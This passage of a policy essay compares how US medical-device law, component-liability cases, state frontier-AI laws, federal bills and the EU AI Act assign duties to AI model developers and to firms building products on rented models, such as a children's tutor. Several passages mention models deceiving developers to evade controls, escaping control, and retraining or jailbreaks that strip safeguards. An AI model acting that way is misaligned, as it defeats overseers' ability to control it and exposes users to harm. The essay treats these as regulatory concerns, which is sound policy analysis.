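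The maker of a medical device often has to satisfy the FDA before selling it. The FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023) covers devices that contain general software such as an operating system. The manufacturer generally gives up control over how that software develops but remains responsible for the safety and effectiveness of the whole device. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer record the exact version, explain why the software suits the device, test it in the device and assess the risks. If a failure could probably kill or seriously injure someone, the manufacturer should also show that the software's developer used sound methods.

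That last recommendation complicates Perault's contrast between how people use a technology and how they build it. In medicine, a dangerous use gives the regulator a reason to ask how the technology was built.

An education law that followed this pattern would suit the tutor well in some respects. The firm's duties would follow from the product's purpose and its young audience. The jealous boyfriend would count as a new intended use even if the firm kept calling the product a tutor, because officials could look at its design and advertising. The firm could not excuse itself by blaming the company that trained the model.

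The pattern works less well for the abilities that the tutor is supposed to lack. The FDA wants to know what stops a device from running software it doesn't need, such as word processors or games. The tutor firm cannot take toxicology out of a rented model the way a manufacturer can leave games off a heart monitor. Ideally, the FDA would also like a device to check its software version at start-up and shut down safely if the version is wrong. But a rented model runs on its provider's computers, where the provider can change it. An FDA committee paper on AI mental-health devices describes the models behind such products as "intended to change rapidly over time", and says they may not themselves be medical devices.

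General assistants raise a different problem because they have hardly any particular purpose. OpenAI markets ChatGPT Health, which works with users' own medical records, as a product that does not diagnose. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that this disclaimer is not enough to avoid FDA regulation, and notes that OpenAI has acknowledged users routinely ask its original chatbot about their health. Under the federal rule, such knowledge can be evidence of intent. But a maker's wording still matters a great deal. According to a summary on Mondaq, the FDA leaves low-risk wellness products such as fitness apps alone if they make no claims about diagnosing or treating disease. Makers therefore have a reason to keep their claims vague.

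An early success for this system was a narrow product. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what the company calls the first medical software with a language model that talks to patients. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device* reports that the product is available only by prescription and logs blood sugar, meals and symptoms through conversation. A physician, not the model, sets the insulin-dosing instructions. UpDoc could separate the riskiest decision from the model, as in the hot-dog example, and a regulator could check that separation. The tutor firm can't do the same because its product is open conversation.

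### How liability law treats the maker of a component

US liability law addresses the relationship between the tutor firm and its supplier more directly. The Tennessee Supreme Court's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) concerned a microwave oven production line at a Sharp factory in Memphis, which included six presses made by Komatsu. Each press had a "light curtain", an infrared beam that stopped the line when interrupted. A robotic unloader stood in the path of the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that beam switched off. Davis, a worker, reached in to remove scrap metal. A colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand.

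Davis sued Komatsu. A federal trial court rejected the claim, finding that the presses were not unreasonably dangerous when they left Komatsu's factory. A federal appeals court then asked the Tennessee court whether state law contained the rule on components that the trial court had applied. The Tennessee court said it did, and adopted the version in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. The seller of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

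- The component is defective in itself, and the defect causes the harm.
- The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

Without this limit, a component maker would need experts in every customer's line of business to check products it had no part in developing. Substantial participation can mean designing a component specifically for the product, or helping redesign the product around the component. Building to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice is not enough. The court also cited a case in which the supplier of a sound raw material was not liable for an allegedly defective medical device that another company made from it.

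Like a raw material, a general-purpose model goes into thousands of products its developer never sees. If the tutor firm writes a jealous-boyfriend prompt and markets the result to children, the firm resembles Sharp and the developer Komatsu. If the model starts encouraging self-harm during an ordinary fractions exercise, the model itself looks defective. If the developer trains a special version for the firm and helps design the character, it has probably participated substantially.

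But unlike a factory press, which can do little besides press, a model brings all its abilities into the tutor. It is hard to say when an unwanted ability is a defect, because knowledge of toxicology is a hazard in a product for children but a selling point in one for chemists. If the law required developers to publish a specification of how their models should behave, as Lambert proposes, a court could distinguish a model that malfunctioned from one that did what its developer intended.

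A model's developer also stays involved after the sale. Komatsu's presses stood in Sharp's factory, but a rented model runs on its developer's computers, which process every question a child asks. It is therefore more reasonable to expect the developer to notice trouble than it was to expect Komatsu to.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida applied the component rule to a language model. The mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using the companion app Character.AI sued its maker and Google. She alleged that Google first built the model underlying the app, contributed technology to the app's design and supplied computing services the app needed. The judge wrote that Google would not become a component supplier just because the app built on similar technology that Google had already made public. The other allegations went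 further, and the judge let the claim proceed. In a statement to Law360, which reported the ruling in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Google denied making the app or any component of it.

The judge had to take the allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling does not establish what Google did. But the judge treated Google's supply of computing power, without which the app allegedly would not have been a product, as support for substantial participation. Any developer that rents out a model supplies both the model and the computers, so a broad reading of the ruling could remove the protection that Komatsu had from many developers. A later court might limit the ruling to companies as closely connected as these two allegedly were.

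### The builder cannot inspect a rented model

Medical-device law would make the tutor firm responsible for a model it cannot examine, and the component rule often would too. Engler (2022) described this problem in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, while the EU was drafting its AI Act. A firm that uses a model over the internet can send it questions and read its answers, but can't remove parts of the model. The firm also pays by the amount of data, which discourages extensive testing.

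Engler proposed that developers hand over the model itself, with documentation of its data and training, if they want customers to use it for high-stakes purposes such as hiring, medicine, education or finance. The customer could then test the finished product as much as it liked and take full responsibility for it. Lawmakers would not have to divide duties between the companies or define a general-purpose model.

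Engler admitted that the plan would probably make misuse slightly worse. That drawback is more serious now than when his examples were GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. If the developer had to give the tutor firm the weights, a thief could steal them from either company. The firm would also need staff and hardware for tests it has probably never run.

A tutoring firm could avoid some of this by choosing an open-weight model, which it can already download and inspect. But in Lei and colleagues' tests, open-weight models were much worse than the leading commercial ones at staying on topic. A rule intended to make tutors safer might therefore push firms towards models that are easier to inspect but harder to restrict.

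The FDA has raised an alternative that would not require transferring the model's weights. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Many of these devices rely on other companies' general-purpose models (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) lists "foundation model device master files" among the paper's topics. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a model developer could give the FDA confidential information, which device makers could refer to in their applications without seeing it. A file would not mean the FDA had approved the model, and the device maker would remain responsible. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is for discussion only and proposes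 no change in policy.

For the strongest models, this looks better than handing over the weights, if the regulator has staff who can understand the file. It also restores much of model-level oversight, because officials would be examining one model on behalf of many products.

### Leicht's objection

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht rejects the product approach more broadly. He also uses the example of a children's tutor, arguing that the teaching ability and general knowledge that make a model a good tutor could also help a dangerous criminal. In his view, product law has no good way to weigh such benefits against harms, since a company's liability for one injury does not shrink because its system helped a million other people. He expects rules to pile up as each interest group demands protection against the harm in its own field and few people defend the wider benefits.

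The pile-up is a real danger, but the tutor is a poor example of it. A product rule can require the tutor to block toxicology while allowing it in a hospital's assistant, which filtering the training data cannot do. Overseeing the product allows different trade-offs for different users, as long as each product's restrictions work.

Leicht also argues that autonomous agents break the link between a tool and the person responsible for it. An agent might serve many people at once or act on vague instructions, and its developer cannot predict in detail what it will do. This is a serious problem for assigning liability after harm occurs, but less so for duties that apply beforehand, because a regulator can examine a firm's decision to give an agent access to a bank account or a class of children.

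He adds that some harms come from many products together. If smartphones and social media damaged teenagers' mental health, no review of the first iPhone or of a single app would have revealed it. He expects the same of AI companions and advisers. But examining a model or its developer before release would not reveal such an effect either. Identifying and addressing it would take research on the people using the products, followed by rules for the whole class.

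Leicht would aim policy at what goes into AI, such as computing power and the companies that develop the models. He accepts that this would leave some preventable harms in place, such as scams. That is a serious drawback if the main worry is what a chatbot does to a 12-year-old. His case is strongest for models that a company uses only internally, which product rules do not cover. He also doubts that such rules would restrain a developer that feels forced by a race to launch an unsafe system and will risk the penalties.

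## The case for overseeing the developer

Leicht would rather aim policy at the companies that develop the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the fullest defence of that idea in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They distinguish between a law's trigger, which determines whom it applies to, and the duties that follow. They want the trigger to be a characteristic of the company, such as how much it spends on research. The duties would then cover all the company's risky work at the leading edge of AI, including training, security and its internal use of models it never sells.

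The proposal covers only new dangers from the most advanced systems, such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that deceive their developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on models and uses may still be needed, but want them to play a smaller part.

### Why they reject the model and its uses as triggers

Their case against model-based triggers partly repeats the complaint that training compute is a worsening guide to ability, but they add that it is also becoming hard to count. In 2025 they cited estimates that later training took 10 to 20 percent of a model's total compute, up from about 1 percent when lawmakers first proposed thresholds. States would also have to decide whether the total includes compute that another model used to write the training data, whether work repeated after a crash counts twice, and when training ends for a model that keeps learning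 after release. Each question has several defensible answers, so states could choose different ones, and companies could count their compute in ways that keep them just below the threshold.

A law could instead apply to developers whose models have specific dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them, and that such a law would reward developers for not knowing what their models can do. If it applied only to developers whose models had shown a tendency to deceive, a developer could avoid it by not testing for deception. This second objection is strong because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about their models.

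Some dangers come from a developer's conduct or from its models in combination, rather than from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models, a powerful agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass an inspection alone, but together they could be dangerous. The example is directly relevant to products restricted by filtering the training data, since O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information well once they were given it.

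They object to use-based rules mainly because a model's tendency to deceive would arise in training, and customers would have little chance of detecting it. They also think such rules can burden far more people than rules for developers do. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from many businesses that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans or schooling. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement.

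HB 1709 is good evidence against broad rules on use, but much weaker evidence against a narrow rule for one kind of product, such as companion chatbots sold to children. A rule like that would not regulate employers.

### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law mostly regulates medicines one product at a time, because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. It regulates many financial firms as institutions, because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. A restricted product built on a rented model is more like a bank account than a pill. Fable 5's restrictions, for example, depend on classifiers that Anthropic has to keep running and can quickly loosen.

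Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on developing broadly capable AI models, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They expect five to ten American companies to be at the leading edge, and think generalist legislators can follow changes in those companies' budgets more easily than changes in their training methods. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on computing power, or combine spending with a compute threshold.

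McCandlish has since strengthened the argument by disclosing that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. A compute threshold at that level would miss those models, whereas a spending trigger would apply to the company regardless of how much compute any one model used. But Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. Even with the cost of staff and experiments, a company might train a model above the American compute threshold for far less than $1 billion and not be covered by the law.

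The trigger could come with light or heavy duties, and Ball and Ramakrishnan decline to choose between them, partly because they may disagree with each other. At a minimum, a developer might have to disclose its riskiest activities and any dangerous abilities it finds. A stricter law might require a written plan for managing risks, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the most dangerous decisions. The strictest version would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences, constant inspection and security clearances for staff.

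Ball and Ramakrishnan show the advantage of their approach most clearly with disclosure. A law that requires a report on each new model has to define "new", which is difficult when developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust existing models. Their approach would avoid this problem by having the company report on all its models and systems at regular intervals, and also whenever it makes a decision likely to add major abilities or serious risk.

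### Evasion and small firms with dangerous models

A company might try to split its research budget among subsidiaries to keep each one below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, as banking regulators do with companies under common control. They expect such tricks to be obvious because so few firms are involved.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that a spending trigger misses small firms with dangerous models. If cheap models become able to help build a biological weapon, overseeing the biggest spenders won't contain the danger. They reply first that the largest developers would still create distinctive risks and still need oversight. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had the dangerous models, lawmakers could write a separate set of company rules for them. If the models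 spread further, governments might restrict who could possess or use them, but that would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan also recommend spending heavily to make essential infrastructure harder to attack, but they admit that "we do not have any very good answer" to the wider problem.

That concession is candid and fair, but it is a large one. Overseeing a few rich companies lets the public learn early what the best models can do, but it does little to stop a smaller company from releasing something similar a year later.

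### What California and New York enacted

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, combines a test of the model with a test of the company. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual gross revenue above $500 million. Affiliates' revenue counts towards this figure, and most of the duties fall only on large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. But every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

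New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating amendments that lawmakers then passed separately. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. These changes brought the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

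The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased weights and reviews a model before using it extensively in-house. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A rule that applied only once a product went on sale would not produce that information. The office that receives the summaries is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, so the arrangement fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison.

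Neither state adopted their trigger, though. A company with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under either law until it trains a model above 10^26 FLOP. Revenue only affects which companies above that threshold have the heavier duties. The plan New York requires also applies only to the developer's "frontier models", so even a covered company's plan can leave out a capable model trained with less compute. The Claude models that McCandlish described would fall into this gap, although New York counts later training towards the total.

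The revenue test also has the odd result that a laboratory that spends billions on research but sells nothing would not count as a large developer, unless it belonged to a richer group. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover such a laboratory.

New York also defines a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model counts only if it causes death or injury. If an event like the break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody and caused no catastrophe, it would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

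Updating these laws will be slow. California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, but the legislature has to enact them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that agencies can usually revise their own rules much more easily than legislators can amend a statute, though a definition in a statute is harder to overturn in court.

### The proposals before Congress

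A federal draft that circulated in June 2026 would have exempted frontier developers with revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Neither state sets a revenue minimum for ordinary frontier developers. By December, three other proposals had become the main ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in what they mainly regulate.

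The FRONTIER Act is closest to regulating the company. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version in July, with duties that grew with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Under it, licensed outside organisations would judge whether each very large developer had an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises this design because it spares Congress from writing technical standards that might soon be out of date. The July bill also defined incidents more broadly than New York does. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, three of the bill's four kinds of incident, including loss of control, required no actual harm. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.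 Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checking. This would give the government a clear moment to intervene, but a model can do harm inside a company before anyone applies to release it.

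The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would cover both what happens inside AI companies and the harm their models cause outside them. Government evaluators would work within the companies and test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, could limit how quickly a company's models gain abilities and require meaningful human oversight of development. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs also promises civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models. The emergency power would begin almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the other measures would take 18 months.

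SAFE AI is the best match of the three for dangers inside the laboratory, because its tests would not wait for a release. Waiting for a release is a serious weakness when a company can produce three generations of unreleased models between August and November.

### Restricted products under company oversight

When a developer restricts its own model, officials can oversee the company without a new legal category. Anthropic is responsible for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI is responsible for both ChatGPT for Teens and the model behind it. New York's law requires a developer's report on a model to list the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, and officials could compare that list with the product.

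But the developer must publish that report only for a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and its own plan describes how it decides what qualifies. If OpenAI made a teenage version with a new system prompt and an extra classifier, it could reasonably conclude that the model was unchanged and no report was due. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a better rule, which would also cover the teenage version. A developer would have to keep an up-to-date public specification of intended behaviour for every model or system it offers the public, however it divides them up.

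The state laws also don't address the kind of harm a product like this might cause. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, autonomous crimes or a model that escapes control. A chatbot that deepens one teenager's despair falls well short of that definition. Lawmakers could require companies to address such harms, but those requirements would be rules about products.

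These rules don't cover the small firm with the homework tutor, which has trained no large model and spends far less than $1 billion. Light retraining would not bring the firm under New York's definition, which covers only a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered some firms that retrained another company's model, but only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million, far more than the tutor would need. The June federal draft also left most companies that deploy AI outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

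SAFE AI's liability rule doesn't fill the gap, because it applies only to the developer and only to harm that a model's unintended actions cause to third parties. A school would be a third party if the tutor's model broke into its computers, but a child talking to the tutor is a user. Acting as a jealous boyfriend is also hardly unintended when the firm wrote that role into the system prompt.

Overseeing the developer can still protect the child indirectly. If the law requires the developer to prevent its models from helping with weapons, the developer's classifiers will screen the tutor's conversations along with everyone else's. But they won't stop the tutor from flirting unless the developer chooses to screen for that too. And if the firm downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, no developer screens the conversations.

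## How the EU divides duties between models and products

The European Union's AI Act is the fullest attempt so far to oversee both AI models and the products built on them. It puts separate duties on each, so it covers both the small firm with the homework tutor and the company whose model that firm rents. The American laws on AI developers don't cover the small firm.

The Act calls a finished product an "AI system". A company that develops a model or a system and puts it on the market under its own name is its "provider", and an organisation that uses a system in its work is a "deployer". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the rules for providers apply to anyone who sells in the EU, wherever they are based. The large developer is the provider of the model behind the tutor, and the small firm is the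 provider of the tutor itself. The firm is also a "downstream provider", because it builds on someone else's model. A school that uses the tutor in class is a deployer. A company such as OpenAI, which sells products built on its own models, is the provider of both and has both sets of duties.

### Duties for the model

The model rules apply to "general-purpose AI models", which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Under Article 53, the provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to the firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

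The tutor firm can't inspect the model it rents, so the information the developer must give other firms matters most to it. According to the European Commission, this information must cover the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, what a product needs to run the model, and the type and origin of the training data. If the developer doesn't provide it, the firm can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules.

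Articles 51 and 52 single out models with systemic risk, normally those above 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or learning that it will, so the notice may be due before the model exists. Article 55 then requires the provider to:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- report serious incidents
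- protect the model and the computers it runs on.

The Act defines a general-purpose model without a numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added one. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is roughly the amount of computation needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission included language because models that generate it can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and images and video because they also allow a wide range of outputs. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act.

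A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is still exempt if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples include models trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech, sharpen images, play chess or predict the weather. The exemption depends on what the model can do, not on what its product allows. A general-purpose model whose system prompt limits it to chess is therefore not exempt, because the model can still do everything else. Even the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on data without dangerous biology would probably not qualify, since they did as well as ordinary models on other subjects.

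A developer also can't avoid the model duties by selling only a product. The Commission treats a model as on the market once it is available inside a chatbot or phone app, even if nobody can rent or download the model separately. The model's maker therefore has these duties whatever prompt or persona the product uses.

Safeguards don't release a developer from the extra duties for systemic risk. If its model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the developer may argue that these duties shouldn't apply because the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. But the European Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe. In its view, the model still poses systemic risks, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing. Classifiers like those on Fable 5 can help a developer meet that duty. This approach puts the case for overseeing the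 model into law, and it seems right for any safeguard that the developer can switch off.

The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pretraining run and treats everything the developer does to it afterwards, including further training, as part of the same model. If OpenAI trained one of its models further for ChatGPT for Teens, it would have to update the model's documentation and continue its risk assessment, but it would not have to register a second model. New York's law, by contrast, largely leaves developers to judge when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The EU's approach avoids disputes over whether a changed model counts as new, but one set of documents may have to cover versions that behave very differently, such as one for teenagers and one for chemists.

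### The one-third rule

The Act doesn't say when a company that retrains another company's model becomes that model's provider. The European Commission decided that a company should count as the provider only if its retraining significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the retraining used more than a third of the original training compute.

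Suppose the tutor firm downloads the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, whose training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. The firm then trains it on 1 billion tokens of lessons and model answers, about as much text as several thousand books contain:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

Retraining involves the same parameters as the original training, so only the amount of text matters. The firm would become the provider of a model only if it retrained on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the 15 trillion in the original training data. It uses 5,000 times less than that, so it takes on only product duties.

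A customer often doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, because developers keep it secret. If the customer can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. The tutor firm would use about one-eightieth of the lower figure. But the substitute threshold for this model is about 60 times lower than the real one, so a developer's secrecy can bring its customers closer to having model duties.

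Many firms retrain a model through its developer's service and never hold the weights. The Commission says control of the weights may help decide who made the modification. If the developer made it, its work on the tutor would count as part of the original model.

A company that changes a model enough to become a new provider usually has lighter duties than the original developer. It has to document only its own changes and the data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the new provider takes on all the duties that come with that status.

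The rule spares thousands of small firms paperwork, and the Commission admits that few modifications currently come near the threshold. But the rule is a poor guide to danger. O'Brien and colleagues found that several hundred steps of retraining, which take a tiny fraction of the original compute, could defeat most safeguards on open-weight models. Someone who removed a model's refusals and republished it would normally stay far below one third of the original compute. Yet if GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP to train, another company could use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to modify it without crossing the threshold, about thirty times the amount that brings a new model under the systemic-risk rules. The Commission calls the test "indicative", so it could treat a smaller but dangerous change as significant. It would do better to state explicitly that this applies to retraining that removes safeguards.

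The tutor firm could also take on a model provider's duties without retraining the model. If a developer clearly bars customers from using its model in the EU, and the firm sells a tutor built on that model there anyway, the European Commission considers the firm the model's provider. A small firm has good reason to read its supplier's terms carefully, because it would struggle to document how a model it didn't make was trained.

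### Duties for the product

The product rules depend mostly on what a product is for. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and recognising emotions in workplaces and schools. The next category is high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. Providers of these products must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, make human oversight possible and show before sale that the product meets the requirements.

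Article 50 adds transparency duties. People must be able to tell when they are talking to an AI system, and a provider whose product generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Most other products have no extra duties under the Act.

The same small firm could find itself in several of these categories:

| What the firm sells | Its position under the AI Act |
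|---|---|
| Homework help for families | Transparency duties |
| The same tutor, retrained on 1 billion tokens | Transparency duties |
| A version for schools that scores exams | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
| A version that reads boredom in pupils' faces during class | Banned, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons |
| A jealous boyfriend for 12-year-olds | Transparency duties, and possibly banned |

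Some products are hard to classify. The high-risk list includes systems that evaluate what pupils have learned in educational institutions, including when the results are used to steer their further learning. A tutoring product that marks exercises and chooses the next lesson does much the same thing, and its status might depend on whether the firm sells it to schools or to parents. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026. A provider whose product is on the list can still conclude that it poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment and register the product.

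The Act defines a product's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A European firm that keeps its claims vague may therefore have more room to avoid a high-risk label than it would under a rule like the one in American medical-device law, which lets officials look beyond the maker's claims.

The jealous boyfriend product may break the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, which include a person's age. But the ban applies only if the product materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A regulator would have to prove that this particular product does so, and the firm has no general duty to test for it before launch.

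Under Article 25, someone who changes a product's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. If a school used the family tutor to score entrance exams, the school would replace the tutor firm as the provider, though the firm would normally have to help the school comply. Responsibility goes to whoever chose the dangerous use, much as it did in the component cases in American liability law.

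### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the Act before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect. The technical standards companies needed were late, and so were many national regulators. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses, including those in education, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices now start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

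A high-risk product already on the market when its rules take effect is generally exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. The main exception is products meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 regardless. An exam-scoring tutor launched for private schools in 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. The exemption makes sense for a machine whose design stays fixed, but a rented model's behaviour may change whenever its developer updates it. Replacing the tutor's model would presumably count as a significant design change, but it is less clear whether rewriting its system prompt would.

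Most transparency duties began in August 2026 as planned. The Omnibus delayed only the duty to mark AI-generated output, until December 2, and only for products already on the market. The delay did not apply to the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only postponed the problem. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk products, and the Omnibus left most of those demands in place. But it did change several things that matter for restricted products.

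One is the help that suppliers must give a product's maker. The provider of a high-risk product and the company that supplies its model must now agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. When Article 25 makes someone a new provider, as with the school, the original provider must also share documents, disclose known limitations and ways the product fails, and give access for testing. Both the model supplier and the original provider can be fined for refusing. These duties partly solve Engler's problem of the builder who cannot inspect a rented model, and they don't require anyone to hand over the weights.

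The original provider doesn't have to help the school if it has clearly stated that its product must not become a high-risk system, and many companies could say this in their terms. The rules on suppliers' help also don't cover finished products that aren't high-risk, such as the family tutor. There the firm has to rely on the general documentation that model providers must normally give their customers, and even that may be missing if the developer has released a less powerful model under a genuinely open licence.

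Of the Act's rules, a new ban comes closest to judging a product by whether its restrictions work. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not sell AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers systems made for something else if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from them without significant technical changes and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

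The European Union lists data cleaning, refusal training, prompts, classifiers and usage restrictions as possible safeguards. These safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, including when users try to bypass them in foreseeable ways. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A one-off output would probably not break this rule, because the outcome has to be reproducible, but a jailbreak that anyone could copy from a forum might.

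Under the Act, safeguards can't change the status of a model with systemic risk, but a general image generator's legality under the sexual-image ban can depend on them. Both rules make sense, because the first determines who has to keep looking for danger, while the second sets a standard for what the public can get from a product.

### Who supervises which product

The Omnibus also changed who enforces the rules. The AI Office now has sole authority over most products whose provider also developed the model, or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates this power from August 2, 2026. National authorities keep authority over some of these products, including medical devices, toys, critical infrastructure and certain uses in finance, policing and the courts. The AI Office is also responsible for AI built into the largest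 online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

ChatGPT for Teens therefore generally falls to the AI Office, which also oversees the model inside it. The same officials can investigate whether a failure came from the model, the classifiers or the persona, and the company can't blame a supplier. They can enter its EU premises, demand access to the product, order changes and impose fines, which can reach 7 percent of worldwide turnover for a banned practice. A national authority that suspects a problem with the product must refer it to the AI Office. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, which is a long time if the problem is how the chatbot talks to teenagers in distress.

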